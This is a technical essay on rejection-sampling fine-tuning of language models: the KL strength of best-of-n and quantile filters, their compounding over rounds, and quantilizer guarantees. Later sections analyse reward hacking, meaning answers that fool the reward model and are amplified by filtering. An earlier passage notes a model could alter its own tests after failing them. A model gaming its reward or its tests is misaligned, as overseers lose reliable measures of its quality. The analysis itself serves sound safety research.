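Touvron and colleagues also compared sampling temperatures by the highest reward among N answers. For the chat model after RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 samples. The best temperature shifted during training, so they recommend readjusting it as the model changes. Their range is higher than the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert describes as common. RLHF probably makes a model's answers more alike, so a higher temperature is needed to produce answers that differ enough for filtering to be useful.

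Training on samples drawn at a temperature above 1 also has the side effect of slightly flattening the model's distribution, whereas RAFT's temperature of 0.85 sharpens it.

Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests why reward alone is a poor guide for choosing a sampling temperature. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), early rounds of multilingual sampling used random temperatures between 0.2 and 1. High-temperature samples could be creative, but they also switched between languages unnecessarily, so Meta settled on 0.6 for the final round. Before the reward model ranked the candidates, Meta also checked that each answer was in the prompt's language and script. He and colleagues needed a similar check in RAFT+ because their reward model often failed to detect when a translation was in the wrong language.

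### Training only on the last round's samples lost a skill

Up to V3, each Llama 2 chat model trained only on samples from the version before it. The models improved overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues don't identify the cause, though they suggest research on forgetting. Each version started again from the base model, so a skill may have survived only if the kept answers contained enough examples of it. If V2 rhymed less often than V1 and rhyme added little to the reward score, V3's training data would have contained few rhymes.

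For later versions, they added top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds. They report, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance.

The fix also changes the filter's strength, by an amount that depends on whether old and new answers compete. Suppose three versions of the model each supply ten answers to a prompt. Keeping one winner from all 30 is best-of-30 on a mixture of the three models, which gives a KL divergence of 2.43 nats from that mixture. Keeping one winner per version gives at most 1.40 nats. Touvron and colleagues don't specify which they did. Under either rule, as with the human translations in ReST, the limit on the density ratio is relative to the mixture, not the newest model.

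### A second reward model looked for overoptimization

To check that the rising reward reflected human preferences, Touvron and colleagues also scored their models with a more general reward model, trained on open-source preference datasets. They had not seen the general score fall while the in-house score rose, and suggest that repeated updates may have helped to prevent this. Meta collected new human comparisons every week, using its latest chat models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on.

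This check is weaker than it sounds because the in-house helpfulness model had also trained partly on open-source preference data, so the two reward models may have shared some errors. If both overrated long answers, for example, their scores would not diverge as the answers grew longer.

Other judges were less favourable to Llama 2 than Meta's own reward models. When GPT-4 compared the chat models with ChatGPT on the same validation prompts, Llama 2's advantage shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. In a human evaluation on about 4,000 other prompts, the 70B model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. These figures can't measure how much the filter overoptimized, because the human and GPT-4 results used different prompts and the final model had gone through PPO as well. But some of the gain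 in reward seems specific to Meta's reward models.

### Llama 3 stated its K and added a second filter

For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and again kept the one with the highest reward, so the nominal strength of one round ranges from 1.40 nats for best-of-10 to 2.43 for best-of-30. Meta ran six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The sampled answers usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, or from the best one for a particular skill.

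In later rounds, Meta added system prompts specifying a desired tone or format. The base distribution for those rounds is therefore that of the model with these prompts, and the KL formula excludes any change the prompts cause.

The fine-tuning data also contained synthetic examples and a little human writing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the share that came from rejection sampling only for the multilingual data, where it was 18.8%. After collecting the examples, Meta counted one as high quality if its reward score was in the top quartile or if a Llama 3 model gave it the maximum rating. The model rated general English examples on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following and tone, and code examples on a two-point scale covering bugs and the user's intention.

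### Joining two filters with "or" loosens the cutoff

The reward model and the Llama judge often disagreed, and Meta kept any example that either one marked as high quality, so more disagreement means more examples pass. The table assumes, for illustration, that the judge also gives its top rating to a quarter of the data.

| Overlap between the two filters | Kept with "or" | KL (nats) | Kept with "and" | KL (nats) |
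|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same examples | 25% | 1.39 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Independent | 44% | 0.83 | 6% | 2.77 |
| No examples in common | 50% | 0.69 | 0% | none left |

A lenient judge loosens the rule much further. If it gave its top rating to 60% of the data independently of the reward score, 70% would pass and optimization strength would fall to 0.36 nats.

Judges do differ this much. *Bagpiper* (2026), a paper on an audio model, kept examples whose average rating on five criteria exceeded 3. With the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B as judge, 75% passed, for a strength of 0.29 nats. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, all of the same examples passed. If a pipeline kept every example that either passed this second judge or scored in the top reward quartile, the quartile cutoff would have no effect. The Qwen ratings were also close together, with a median of 3.19 and an upper quartile of 3.38, so raising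 the threshold from 3 to 3.38 would have cut the share kept from 75% to about 25%.

Meta chose the combination because it had the best recall on an internal test set, meaning it kept the largest share of the good examples. But adding a filter with "or" can never lower recall, and keeping every example gives perfect recall. Judging the combination also requires its precision, the share of kept examples that are good, which Meta doesn't report.

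There is still a reasonable case for "or". It keeps good answers that one grader scores too low, and best-of-K has already selected strongly on the reward model's score. The "or" rule also limits how strict the second filter can be, since at least a quarter of the data always passes. However, a bad answer can get through if just one grader mistakenly scores it highly.

### Why the two strengths can't simply be added

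The 1.40 nats from best-of-10 and the 1.39 from keeping the top quartile can't be added to give 2.79 for the pipeline, because they measure selection from different distributions. Best-of-10 picks among answers to the same prompt, and the quartile filter then picks among the winners from different prompts. How much the quartile filter adds to the selection among answers depends on how scores vary between prompts.

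Suppose some prompts score so much higher than others that the top quartile contains every winner from a quarter of the prompts and none from the rest. The total is then 2.79 nats, of which 1.40 comes from choosing answers and 1.39 from dropping prompts.

If scores have the same distribution on every prompt, the quartile keeps only winners from about the top 2.8% of the base distribution, and the strength is 3.57 nats, all from choosing answers. This is more than the sum of 1.40 and ln 4 because 1.40 is an average over all the winners, while the quartile keeps the highest ones, whose probability best-of-10 has already multiplied by 7.7 to 10. Their average log ratio is 2.18, and adding ln 4 gives 3.57.

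The strength of answer selection is between 1.40 and 3.57 nats for best-of-10 and, by the same calculation, between 2.43 and 4.66 nats for best-of-30. These ranges apply to rejection-sampled data filtered only by the quartile rule. Adding the Llama judge keeps more examples, which lowers the total strength by an unknown amount.

Using the same reward model twice also repeats its errors. A winning answer that the model overrated is more likely than other winners to reach the top quartile, so the quartile cutoff is not an independent check of the winner's quality.

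Meta then removed near-duplicates. It grouped similar dialogues, sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and went down each list, keeping an example only if it was not too similar to those already chosen. It also trained several times on some high-quality sources and used less data from others. These steps change the mixture further, and the paper doesn't give the share of data that remained after them.

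### Requiring a perfect score removed hard coding problems

Some of Llama 3's rejection-sampled coding answers contained bugs. Meta couldn't check them all by running them, because many mixed explanation with fragments of code or pseudocode. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and kept only answers that scored 2 in total. Requiring both points makes the cutoff stricter than either test alone.

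Models trained on this data did worse on benchmarks, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Requiring an answer to earn both points can widen the gap in pass rates between easy and hard problems. If answers to easy problems pass each test 90% of the time and answers to hard problems pass 50% of the time, and the tests are independent, then 81% of the easy problems' answers pass both tests but only 25% of the hard problems' answers do.

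Meta kept the perfect-score requirement and revised answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed. This restored the hard problems, and Meta reports that the resulting balance performed best on benchmarks. Meta doesn't report the size of the drop or the acceptance rate. Repeated revision also adds a risk compared with a single round of filtering. The final answer may be one that the model would hardly ever write unaided, and each new attempt is another chance to produce an error that the judge misses.

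For its separate set of synthetic coding problems, Meta could run the solutions against tests. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model revised them. This check also had a loophole, since Llama 3 wrote the tests and could change both the tests and the code after a failure.

### Later reports often give difficulty cutoffs instead of reward cutoffs

The main cutoff reported in Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) is based on difficulty. Meta used Llama models to label examples as easy and removed more than half of the fine-tuning data. For Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, it removed 95%. Keeping one example in 20 gives a KL of 3.00 nats relative to the full dataset, but the filter selects for difficulty, not high reward. Meta wanted a light fine-tuning stage because heavier training had left the model less able to explore during reinforcement learning. Meta does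 not report the number of samples per prompt or a reward cutoff.

NVIDIA has published some exact rules for filtering problems by difficulty. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) sampled eight answers to each reinforcement learning question and dropped questions with a pass rate of 0.75 or higher. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a similar rule to divide software repair problems between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It samples eight patches per problem and counts a patch as passing if its similarity to the correct patch scores above 0.5. In three of the datasets, problems with at least four passing patches go to fine-tuning. Most harder problems go to reinforcement learning, provided that at least one patch has some similarity to the correct one. A problem with a true pass rate of 50% has a 64% chance of entering the fine-tuning set, while one with a pass rate of 25% has an 11% chance.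 Because at least half the sampled patches pass on each fine-tuning problem, keeping only those patches applies mild selection, at most 0.69 nats as estimated from the eight samples.

A sample count isn't enough to calculate the strength of every filter. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* reports four candidates per query, which would mean 0.64 nats under a true best-of-4 rule. But its developers accept or reject candidates by fixed standards, including a model's assessment of the reasoning, so the strength depends on how many candidates pass. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling "multiple" responses and keeping the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. Its description of this step omits both the sample count and the pass rate for each prompt. The missing sample count matters little, because the strength of a correct-only filter depends on the pass rate.

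Other developers name a reward model but no cutoff. *Llama-Nemotron* used one to choose among "multiple generations" for chat prompts. The filter in *GLM-4.5* (2025) removes malformed answers, checks those with objective solutions, and uses reward models for subjective questions. *GLM-5* (2026) filters slide-design data with the same rewards it uses for reinforcement learning, so any flaw in those rewards affects both stages. People preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's 67.5% of the time, but that result reflects the whole pipeline, not the filter alone.

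The reported benefits of this kind of filtering are mixed. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model for images and video, describes a recipe that raised an average benchmark score from 75.32 to 76.33, in part by training on the responses the reward model scored highest. NVIDIA left rejection fine-tuning out of its 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model after finding no gain from it. Neither account gives the strength of its filter, so we can't tell whether a difference in cutoffs explains the disagreement.

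Some stated cutoffs are not based on reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes rules against malformed examples, repetitive reasoning and certain political phrases. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA dropped reasoning answers shorter than 5,000 tokens to favour developed, multi-step solutions. It also required a judge confidence of at least 0.90 for some free-form answers about videos. The length rule probably removes many answers to easy problems and some efficient answers to hard ones.

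### When another model writes the answers

Much of the newer training data comes from models other than the one being trained. NVIDIA took the reasoning answers for Nemotron 3.5 Super from Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, all made by other developers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) relied mainly on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The strength formulas still describe the filter in these cases, but they measure distance from the model that wrote the answers. Best-of-10 can make an answer at most ten times as likely as it was under that model. If the model in training was 1,000 times less likely to write the answer, the filter's output can be up to 10,000 times as likely to contain it as the output of the model in training. The same applies to the smaller Llama 2 models, which learned from the 70B model's selected answers.

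The source of the answers can matter more than the filter. In Meta's early coding experiments for Llama 3, the 8B and 70B models improved significantly when Meta trained them on data from a larger, more capable model. The 405B model gained nothing from training on data it had generated itself and sometimes got worse, so Meta added feedback from running the code.

*K2-Horizon* also used correctness as a gentler filter. It replayed the correct solutions during the decay phase of training and apparently kept the incorrect ones in the main phase. If half the solutions were correct and the model saw each of those twice, the KL divergence from the unfiltered data would be only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 for discarding every incorrect solution.

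## How much of the filter's strength reaches the trained model, and how does it add up over rounds?

The filter's strength is the KL divergence between the base distribution π₀ and the filtered target π, which is the distribution of kept answers. For best-of-8, it is 1.20 nats. The model's movement is the KL divergence between π₀ and the trained model π_θ. The two are equal if training reproduces the target exactly, which it rarely does.

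### Training minimizes the distance that remains

The next-token loss on a whole answer is −ln π_θ(y). Its average over the filtered target is

loss = H(π) + KL(π‖π_θ)

H(π) is the target's entropy, which measures how varied the kept answers are. Training can't change it, so training minimizes the KL from the target to the model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive this for best-of-n samples in *BOND*, and Gulcehre and colleagues derive it for ReST's filtered mixture.

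Before training, π_θ is the base model. If the training answers were sampled from it at temperature 1, the part of the loss that training can remove is KL(π‖π₀), which is exactly the filter's strength. For best-of-8, that is 1.20 nats per answer. A 150-token answer with a loss of 1 nat per token has a total loss of 150 nats, so the removable part is less than 1% of the total. This is probably one reason Gui and colleagues found plain fine-tuning on best-of-n samples so inefficient.

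A developer can use the same formula to measure how much of the filter's strength reached the trained model. They filter fresh samples from the base model on held-out prompts and average ln π_θ(y) − ln π₀(y) over the kept answers, which equals KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π‖π_θ). For best-of-8, KL(π‖π₀) is about 1.2 nats, so a result of 0.6 nats means that training has removed half of the base model's KL divergence from the filtered distribution.

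### Why the model stops short

A low learning rate or too few passes over the data leaves the model between the base model and the filtered distribution it is trained to match. Suppose the filter keeps the top 10% of answers and the trained model is an even mixture of the base and filtered distributions. It then produces answers in the top 10% 55% of the time and gets half of the filter's gain in mean score, but its KL divergence from the base is only 0.63 nats, 27% of the filter's 2.30.

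Developers can produce the same blend deliberately by mixing in other data. If half the training set is kept answers and half is unfiltered answers from the same model, perfect training would give 0.63 nats. Gulcehre and colleagues include human translations in ReST's training data partly to stop the policy from diverging, but these are too few and too carefully filtered to weaken the filter's effect much.

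The loss also penalizes a model only lightly for writing answers that would fail the filter. If a model gives 90% of its probability to the top tenth of answers and 10% to the rest, the remaining loss can be as low as 0.11 nats, although one answer in ten would fail. The reverse divergence, KL(π_θ‖π), would be infinite, because the model still writes answers that have zero probability under the target. Sessa and colleagues compared the two divergences on a news summarization task with best-of-8 as the target. Training only on the forward divergence, as in ordinary fine-tuning, produced lower reward percentiles than training only on the reverse. An equal mix of the two did about as well as the reverse alone and matched the target closely by both measures.

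Gui and colleagues improve efficiency by also using the worst of the n answers. They show that if a model matched best-of-n exactly, its log odds of writing the best answer rather than the worst would exceed the base model's by an average of

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is 18.1 nats, so each pair contains a much clearer signal than the best answer alone. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, was trained on a loss that combines this target with the ordinary one. On dialogue it won about 85% of comparisons with its starting model, close to the 88.9% of true best-of-8, as judged by the same reward model that had picked the answers. When trained on the pairs alone, the model could satisfy the loss by making both answers less likely, and it tended to shift the probability to very long answers.

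### Overfitting can take the model somewhere else

Best-of-8 leaves one answer per prompt. If the model memorizes a 150-token answer that had a log probability of −150 nats under the base model, its KL from the base on that prompt is 150 nats instead of 1.20. The density ratio limit of 8 doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the distribution of best-of-8 answers over unlimited sampling, not to a single answer drawn from it.

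RAFT also showed signs of overfitting, though less extreme ones. When Dong and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, the reward ended up much lower on test prompts than on training prompts. ReST guards against overfitting by lowering the learning rate each time the threshold rises, since higher thresholds leave less data. This makes it harder to infer from the threshold how far the model moves.

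### A stricter cutoff leaves fewer examples

The table shows what several rules keep from a budget of 64,000 samples. The last column is the number of kept answers times the nats per answer.

| Rule | Answers kept | Nats per answer | Total nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 32,000 | 0.69 | 22,200 |
| Top 10% | 6,400 | 2.30 | 14,700 |
| Top 1% | 640 | 4.61 | 2,900 |
| Best of 4 | 16,000 | 0.64 | 10,200 |
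| Best of 8 | 8,000 | 1.20 | 9,600 |
| Best of 32 | 2,000 | 2.50 | 5,000 |

The total measures how strongly the kept data favours the target over the base model. It peaks when a top-fraction filter keeps about 37% of samples, or at best-of-5. A stricter cutoff moves the target further from the base model but provides less evidence about how to reach it. That tradeoff can still be worthwhile if the model generalizes well from one prompt to another, because it may then need few examples.

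RAFT's comparison of K = 8 with K = 32 doesn't test this trade-off, because both runs trained on the same number of answers per round. The K = 32 run generated four times as many samples per round but converged in 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18, so it needed roughly 2.7 times as many samples in total.

### What perfect copying would do over many rounds

Suppose the model copies its target exactly after every round and samples at temperature 1, and the reward model stays the same.

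With a top-fraction filter, the first round keeps only the top fraction q of the original distribution. The second round keeps the top q of that, which is the top q² of the original. After T rounds, the model is the original restricted to its top q^T, and its KL divergence from the original is T · ln(1/q).

With best-of-n, the chance that the winner falls at or below percentile u is uⁿ, since all n draws must do so. If the next round draws n answers from this new distribution, the chance becomes (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². That is best-of-n² on the original model. After T rounds it is best-of-n^T, as Sessa and colleagues also observe, and the KL is

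T · ln n − 1 + 1/n^T

With a fixed threshold τ, every answer scores above τ after the first round. The second round rejects nothing, so the model does not change.

The table gives the total KL from the original model, in nats, for three rules that each keep an eighth of the answers in the first round.

| Rounds | Best of 8 | Top eighth | Unchanged threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
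| 2 | 3.17 | 4.16 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 5.24 | 6.24 | 2.08 |
| 15 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 2.08 |

Each later round of best-of-8 adds almost 2.08 nats to the total, although it moves the model only 1.20 nats from the previous round's model. As with Llama 3's two filters, the separate strengths don't add up to the total. The totals for best-of-8 and the top eighth never differ by more than one nat, so the difference is a much smaller share of the total after many rounds than after one.

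Fifteen rounds of best-of-8 use only 120 samples per prompt but amount to best-of-35-trillion. If scores were normally distributed, the mean would rise by about 7.6 standard deviations. But the KL from the original model π₀ can't exceed −ln π₀(y) for the best answer y, because the model can at most learn to write that answer every time. Training reaches this limit almost at once when the best answer is short and factual, though a long answer may allow a KL of 30 nats or more.

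If the threshold τ rises between steps, as it does in ReST, and the model copied the filtered answers perfectly, the final model would be the original restricted to answers above the last τ, whatever the earlier values were. In practice, copying is imperfect, so later rounds at the same threshold still help. If the first round produces an even blend of base and target, 56% of the blend's answers pass, and the filter's strength in the second round is 0.58 nats. These extra rounds bring the model closer to the same target, whereas further rounds of best-of-n also move the target.

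### RAFT ended below its first target

The RAFT paper reports both the starting model's best-of-K reward, which is the target for the first round of training, and the trained model's final reward.

| Sampling temperature | K | Starting model, best of K | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.198 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.180 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.143 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.294 |

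In every row, the best of K answers from the starting model scored higher than the trained model's answers did on average. Taken at face value, this means a whole run of RAFT raised the reward less than one round of best-of-K selection did.

The two reward columns use slightly different settings. Dong and colleagues tested the trained models on 4,608 held-out prompts at temperature 0.7, sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. They don't state which prompts they used for the starting column, and its temperature presumably varies by row. The temperature difference probably makes the gap look too small in the last three rows, since lower temperatures gave higher rewards in the starting column. The prompts could have the opposite effect if the starting column comes from training prompts. The starting model had already trained on the preferred replies to those prompts, so its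 scores may be too high.

Only the first row uses the same temperature in both columns, and its gap of 1.2 points is large. The starting model scored 0.772 under the test settings, so best-of-8 raised the score by 2.64 points and training raised it by 1.43, or 54% as much. If scores were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 1.85 points and the trained model's gain about 0.77 standard deviations, which is between the gains from best-of-2 and best-of-3. A gain of this size needs at least 0.3 nats of KL. The model may well have moved further in ways that didn't raise the reward, but nothing in the reward suggests a KL anywhere near 30 nats.

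One reason may be that RAFT's rounds mostly used different prompts. Each round drew 2,048 prompts from a set of 82,147, so few can have come up twice in the 30,720 draws over 15 rounds. The second round could build on the first only through habits that carry over between prompts. A warmer tone or a longer answer carries over easily, but the particular insight that made one answer the best of eight usually doesn't.

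Dong and colleagues treated a run as converged when the reward stayed at about the same level for three rounds. If the model had copied the filtered samples perfectly, best-of-8 would have kept adding about 2 nats per round. So RAFT's nominal strength is best read as an upper limit that its training didn't approach, at least as measured by reward.

### Temperature is a second dial

Temperature can affect the first target as much as K does. In RAFT, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the starting model's best-of-8 reward by 0.93 points. Increasing K from 8 to 32 at temperature 1.0 raised the best-of-K reward by 0.95.

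The KL formula for best-of-n doesn't include this effect. In the earlier example of two words with probabilities of 80% and 20%, sampling at temperature 0.85 shifts the distribution 0.0043 nats from the model's own. Over an answer with 100 such choices, the shift adds up to 0.43 nats before any filtering, more than a third of what best-of-8 adds.

This effect also compounds over rounds. With perfect copying and no filter, T rounds of sampling at temperature t produce a model that matches the original sampled at temperature t^T. Fifteen rounds at 0.85 would bring the temperature down to 0.087, and the word that started at 80% would become practically certain. So an unchanged threshold stops moving the model after one round only if the sampling temperature is 1.

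RAFT's models didn't become nearly that repetitive, which is further evidence that they only partly copied their targets. Temperature affected the variety of their answers more clearly than their final reward. With K = 8, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the reward by only 0.055, while the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.230 to 0.263, compared with 0.250 for the starting model. Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature that still gives sensible text, with a larger K to make up for the lower reward.

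### Measured KL and entropy

RAFT's runs with a KL penalty show that the same filter strength can move the model by different amounts. All of them used K = 8, but the model ended up closer to its starting point under a larger penalty, and the final reward fell from 2.143 with no penalty to 2.029 with the largest.

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT++ with GRPO on a Qwen and a LLaMA model. On both, KL from the initial model rose faster under RAFT++ early in training, and entropy fell much faster. They attribute RAFT++'s later slowdown to the low entropy, since a low-entropy model seldom generates different lines of reasoning.

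The filter alone doesn't explain such a large loss of entropy. A pass/fail filter raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a model that matched the target distribution exactly would keep its different correct solutions in their original proportions. The training process must be favouring some of them. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, in which RAFT's updates widen the gap between reasoning paths that are already likely and those that are not. Its remedies include adding a KL penalty and discarding correct answers that the current model already gives a high probability, so that more of the training goes to rarer solutions.

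Chance can also reduce variety, and a strict cutoff speeds this up. Suppose a prompt has two equally common approaches, the score doesn't depend on the approach, and the model exactly copies the proportions among its kept answers. Each round then multiplies the chance that two random answers use different approaches by 1 − 1/N on average, where N is the number of answers kept. With 64 samples per round, keeping the top half reduces that chance from 50% to 31% over 15 rounds, while keeping the top eighth reduces it to 7%. A real model learns from thousands of prompts at once, which should average out much of this drift.

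Xiong and colleagues slowed the loss of entropy without changing the filter. RAFT++ limits how much training on one batch can raise a token's probability relative to its value when the batch was sampled. This limit restricts rare tokens most, because a 20% increase takes a probability of 1% only to 1.2%. When they raised the limit on increases to 28%, the LLaMA model's entropy stayed more stable and its reward was higher late in training.

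KL alone doesn't show this kind of narrowing. *ReCo* (2026) compares GRPO with a reweighted version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Final entropy was 0.0409 under GRPO and 0.1636 under the reweighted version, although KL was on a similar scale. Neither method is filtered fine-tuning, but the measurement problem is the same, because two models can have the same KL while one concentrates on a few answers and the other stays varied. Gui and colleagues likewise found that estimated KL did not reflect large changes in answer length.

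### Many small steps instead of one strict cutoff

Sessa and colleagues deliberately compound best-of-n. Their iterative method trains a model to match best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an "anchor", a copy of the model that they update every 1,000 training steps. When they instead trained toward best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the original model, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller n. The reward kept rising with the moving anchor, and the two approaches earned about the same reward at a given KL.

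A practical version, J-BOND, draws two answers from the anchor and one from the current model for each prompt. It trains on the better of the anchor's two answers and penalizes the current model's answer if it scores below both. The anchor is a moving average of the model's weights, updated continuously. In a test on Google's Gemma 7B, this gave the same reward as updating the anchor every 50 steps, with much less KL from the original model.

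Best-of-2 has a strength of only 0.19 nats, but KL from the original Gemma model rose steadily throughout J-BOND training. The final distance from the original model depends mainly on how fast the anchor moves, how strongly a further KL penalty keeps the model close to the anchor, and when the developer stops training. Google used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1, so a released model with a nominal n of 2 can have undergone much stronger optimization than one round of best-of-2.

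## What does a quantile cutoff guarantee? The link to quantilizers

A top-10% filter can make a harmful answer at most ten times as likely as it was before filtering. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a general version of this limit for a hypothetical agent called a quantilizer. A top-fraction filter follows the same rule, but fine-tuning often breaks the conditions the guarantee depends on.

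### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer has a base distribution over actions, a utility function that ranks them, and a fraction q. It draws an action at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the highest-ranked action.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer trying to make money on the stock market. It might crash the market, because its utility function doesn't count a crash as a loss. A quantilizer could use a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. Human traders hardly ever do anything that would crash a market, so the quantilizer would rarely do so either.

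Taylor's idea makes "satisficing", or settling for a good enough option, more precise. A satisficing agent might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer is very improbable under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds other agents.

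In filtered fine-tuning, the base model supplies the base distribution and the reward model supplies the utility function, so the samples that a top-fraction filter keeps have exactly the same distribution as a quantilizer's choices.

### The bound on hidden costs

Suppose every answer y has a cost c(y) that the reward model ignores. The cost can be zero but never negative. The quantilizer's distribution Q multiplies no answer's probability by more than 1/q, so

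E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) · c(y) = E_π₀[c] / q

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, which is ten times for a top-10% filter and 100 times for a top-1% filter. The proof assumes nothing about the reward model, and the developer doesn't need to know what the cost is.

The proof uses only the maximum density ratio, so the same kind of bound holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, and for top-k of n, with n/k.

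### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy that meets this bound for every possible cost function. To see why, take any policy π that meets it, and pick a cost function that charges 1 for a single answer y and nothing for the others. The bound then becomes

π(y) ≤ π₀(y) / q

The same argument works for every answer, so π can't multiply any answer's probability by more than 1/q. Under that limit, a policy gets the most utility by multiplying the best answer's probability by 1/q, then the next best answer's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens at the top fraction q, so the policy is a quantilizer.

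Keeping only the answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles, rather than the whole top 10%, helps only if the developer knows something about where the reward model's errors are. Taylor's guarantee doesn't require that knowledge. The highest scores are often the most suspicious, and dropping them works well if the worst errors all lie in the top 1%. But if the errors lie in the band that the filter keeps, their probability goes up by a factor of 11.1, compared with 10 when the filter keeps the whole top 10%. For normally distributed scores, the gain also falls from 1.75 to 1.65 standard deviations.

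### When 1% of answers fool the reward model

Suppose 1% of the base model's answers to a prompt use a trick that fools the reward model into giving them the top scores.

| Rule | Share of kept answers that use the trick | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 4% | 4% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Top 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Best of 4 | 3.9% | 4% |
| Best of 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 100% |

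The top-fraction filters reach the limit exactly because the trick's answers rank above all others. Best-of-n keeps one of the trick's answers whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Best-of-100 stays well below its limit because 37% of its batches contain no such answer.

A lenient filter is safer here because ordinary good answers outnumber the bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses this argument for an agent that picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least δ. Even if the corrupt states have zero true reward, the others each have at least δ, so the agent does well when corrupt states are a small share of those it picks from. In the table, nine in ten of the answers that a top-10% filter keeps have accurate scores.

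A little filtering can help even when a stricter filter does harm. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives two common answers, each 49% of the time, and a rare "hack" 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. The unfiltered model's average acceptability is 0.74. Keeping the top 51% of samples by reward raises it to 0.88, because this removes the second common answer. Keeping the top 10% gives 0.80, and keeping the top 2% leaves only the hack, at 0.40.

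### Underrated answers weaken the guarantee on quality

The bound on harm holds for any cost that is never negative. A guarantee on overall quality needs more, as Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows. Carey splits true performance into the explicit reward U, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward I, which it doesn't. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and its average implicit reward is at least −k. If I is never positive, meaning that the explicit reward never underrates an action, then

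true performance of Q ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

Reward models do underrate some answers. If a reward model never underrates an answer by more than b, the guarantee gets worse by (1 − q)b/q. Suppose its errors average zero over the base distribution and b is one standard deviation. A top-10% filter could then keep answers that the model overrates by nine standard deviations on average. This happens if the model underrates every rejected answer by one standard deviation, because errors of −1 on 90% of answers balance errors averaging +9 on the other 10%.

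Carey proves that if there is no limit on how much the reward can underrate an action, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the hidden losses have a limit but the hidden gains don't, either imitation or pure maximization has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between has a worse one.

A limit on the reward model's squared error gives a more useful result. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to bound how errors carry over from one policy to another. For a top-fraction filter, if the root-mean-square error over base answers is ε, the average error over kept answers is at most ε/√q, or 3.2ε for the top 10%. This bound holds whether the reward model scores answers too high or too low. For best-of-N, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* constructs a case in which the shortfall from the best policy grows at least in proportion to ε√N, so some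 growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

### A KL limit gives no such guarantee

A top-10% filter produces a distribution with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the unfiltered one, but a 2.30-nat limit alone is a much weaker constraint than the filter. The table shows how common a harmful behaviour could become under each.

| Rate in the base model | Highest rate under a top-10% filter | Highest rate within 2.30 nats |
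|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 32% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 12% |

KL is an average over the new policy's answers. If the policy uses a rare behaviour a fifth of the time, the behaviour adds to the KL through only a fifth of the answers, and the amount it adds grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. In the last row, the behaviour has become over a billion times as common. This increase has no upper limit as the behaviour gets rarer, so no multiple of the base model's expected cost bounds the new policy's expected cost for every cost function.

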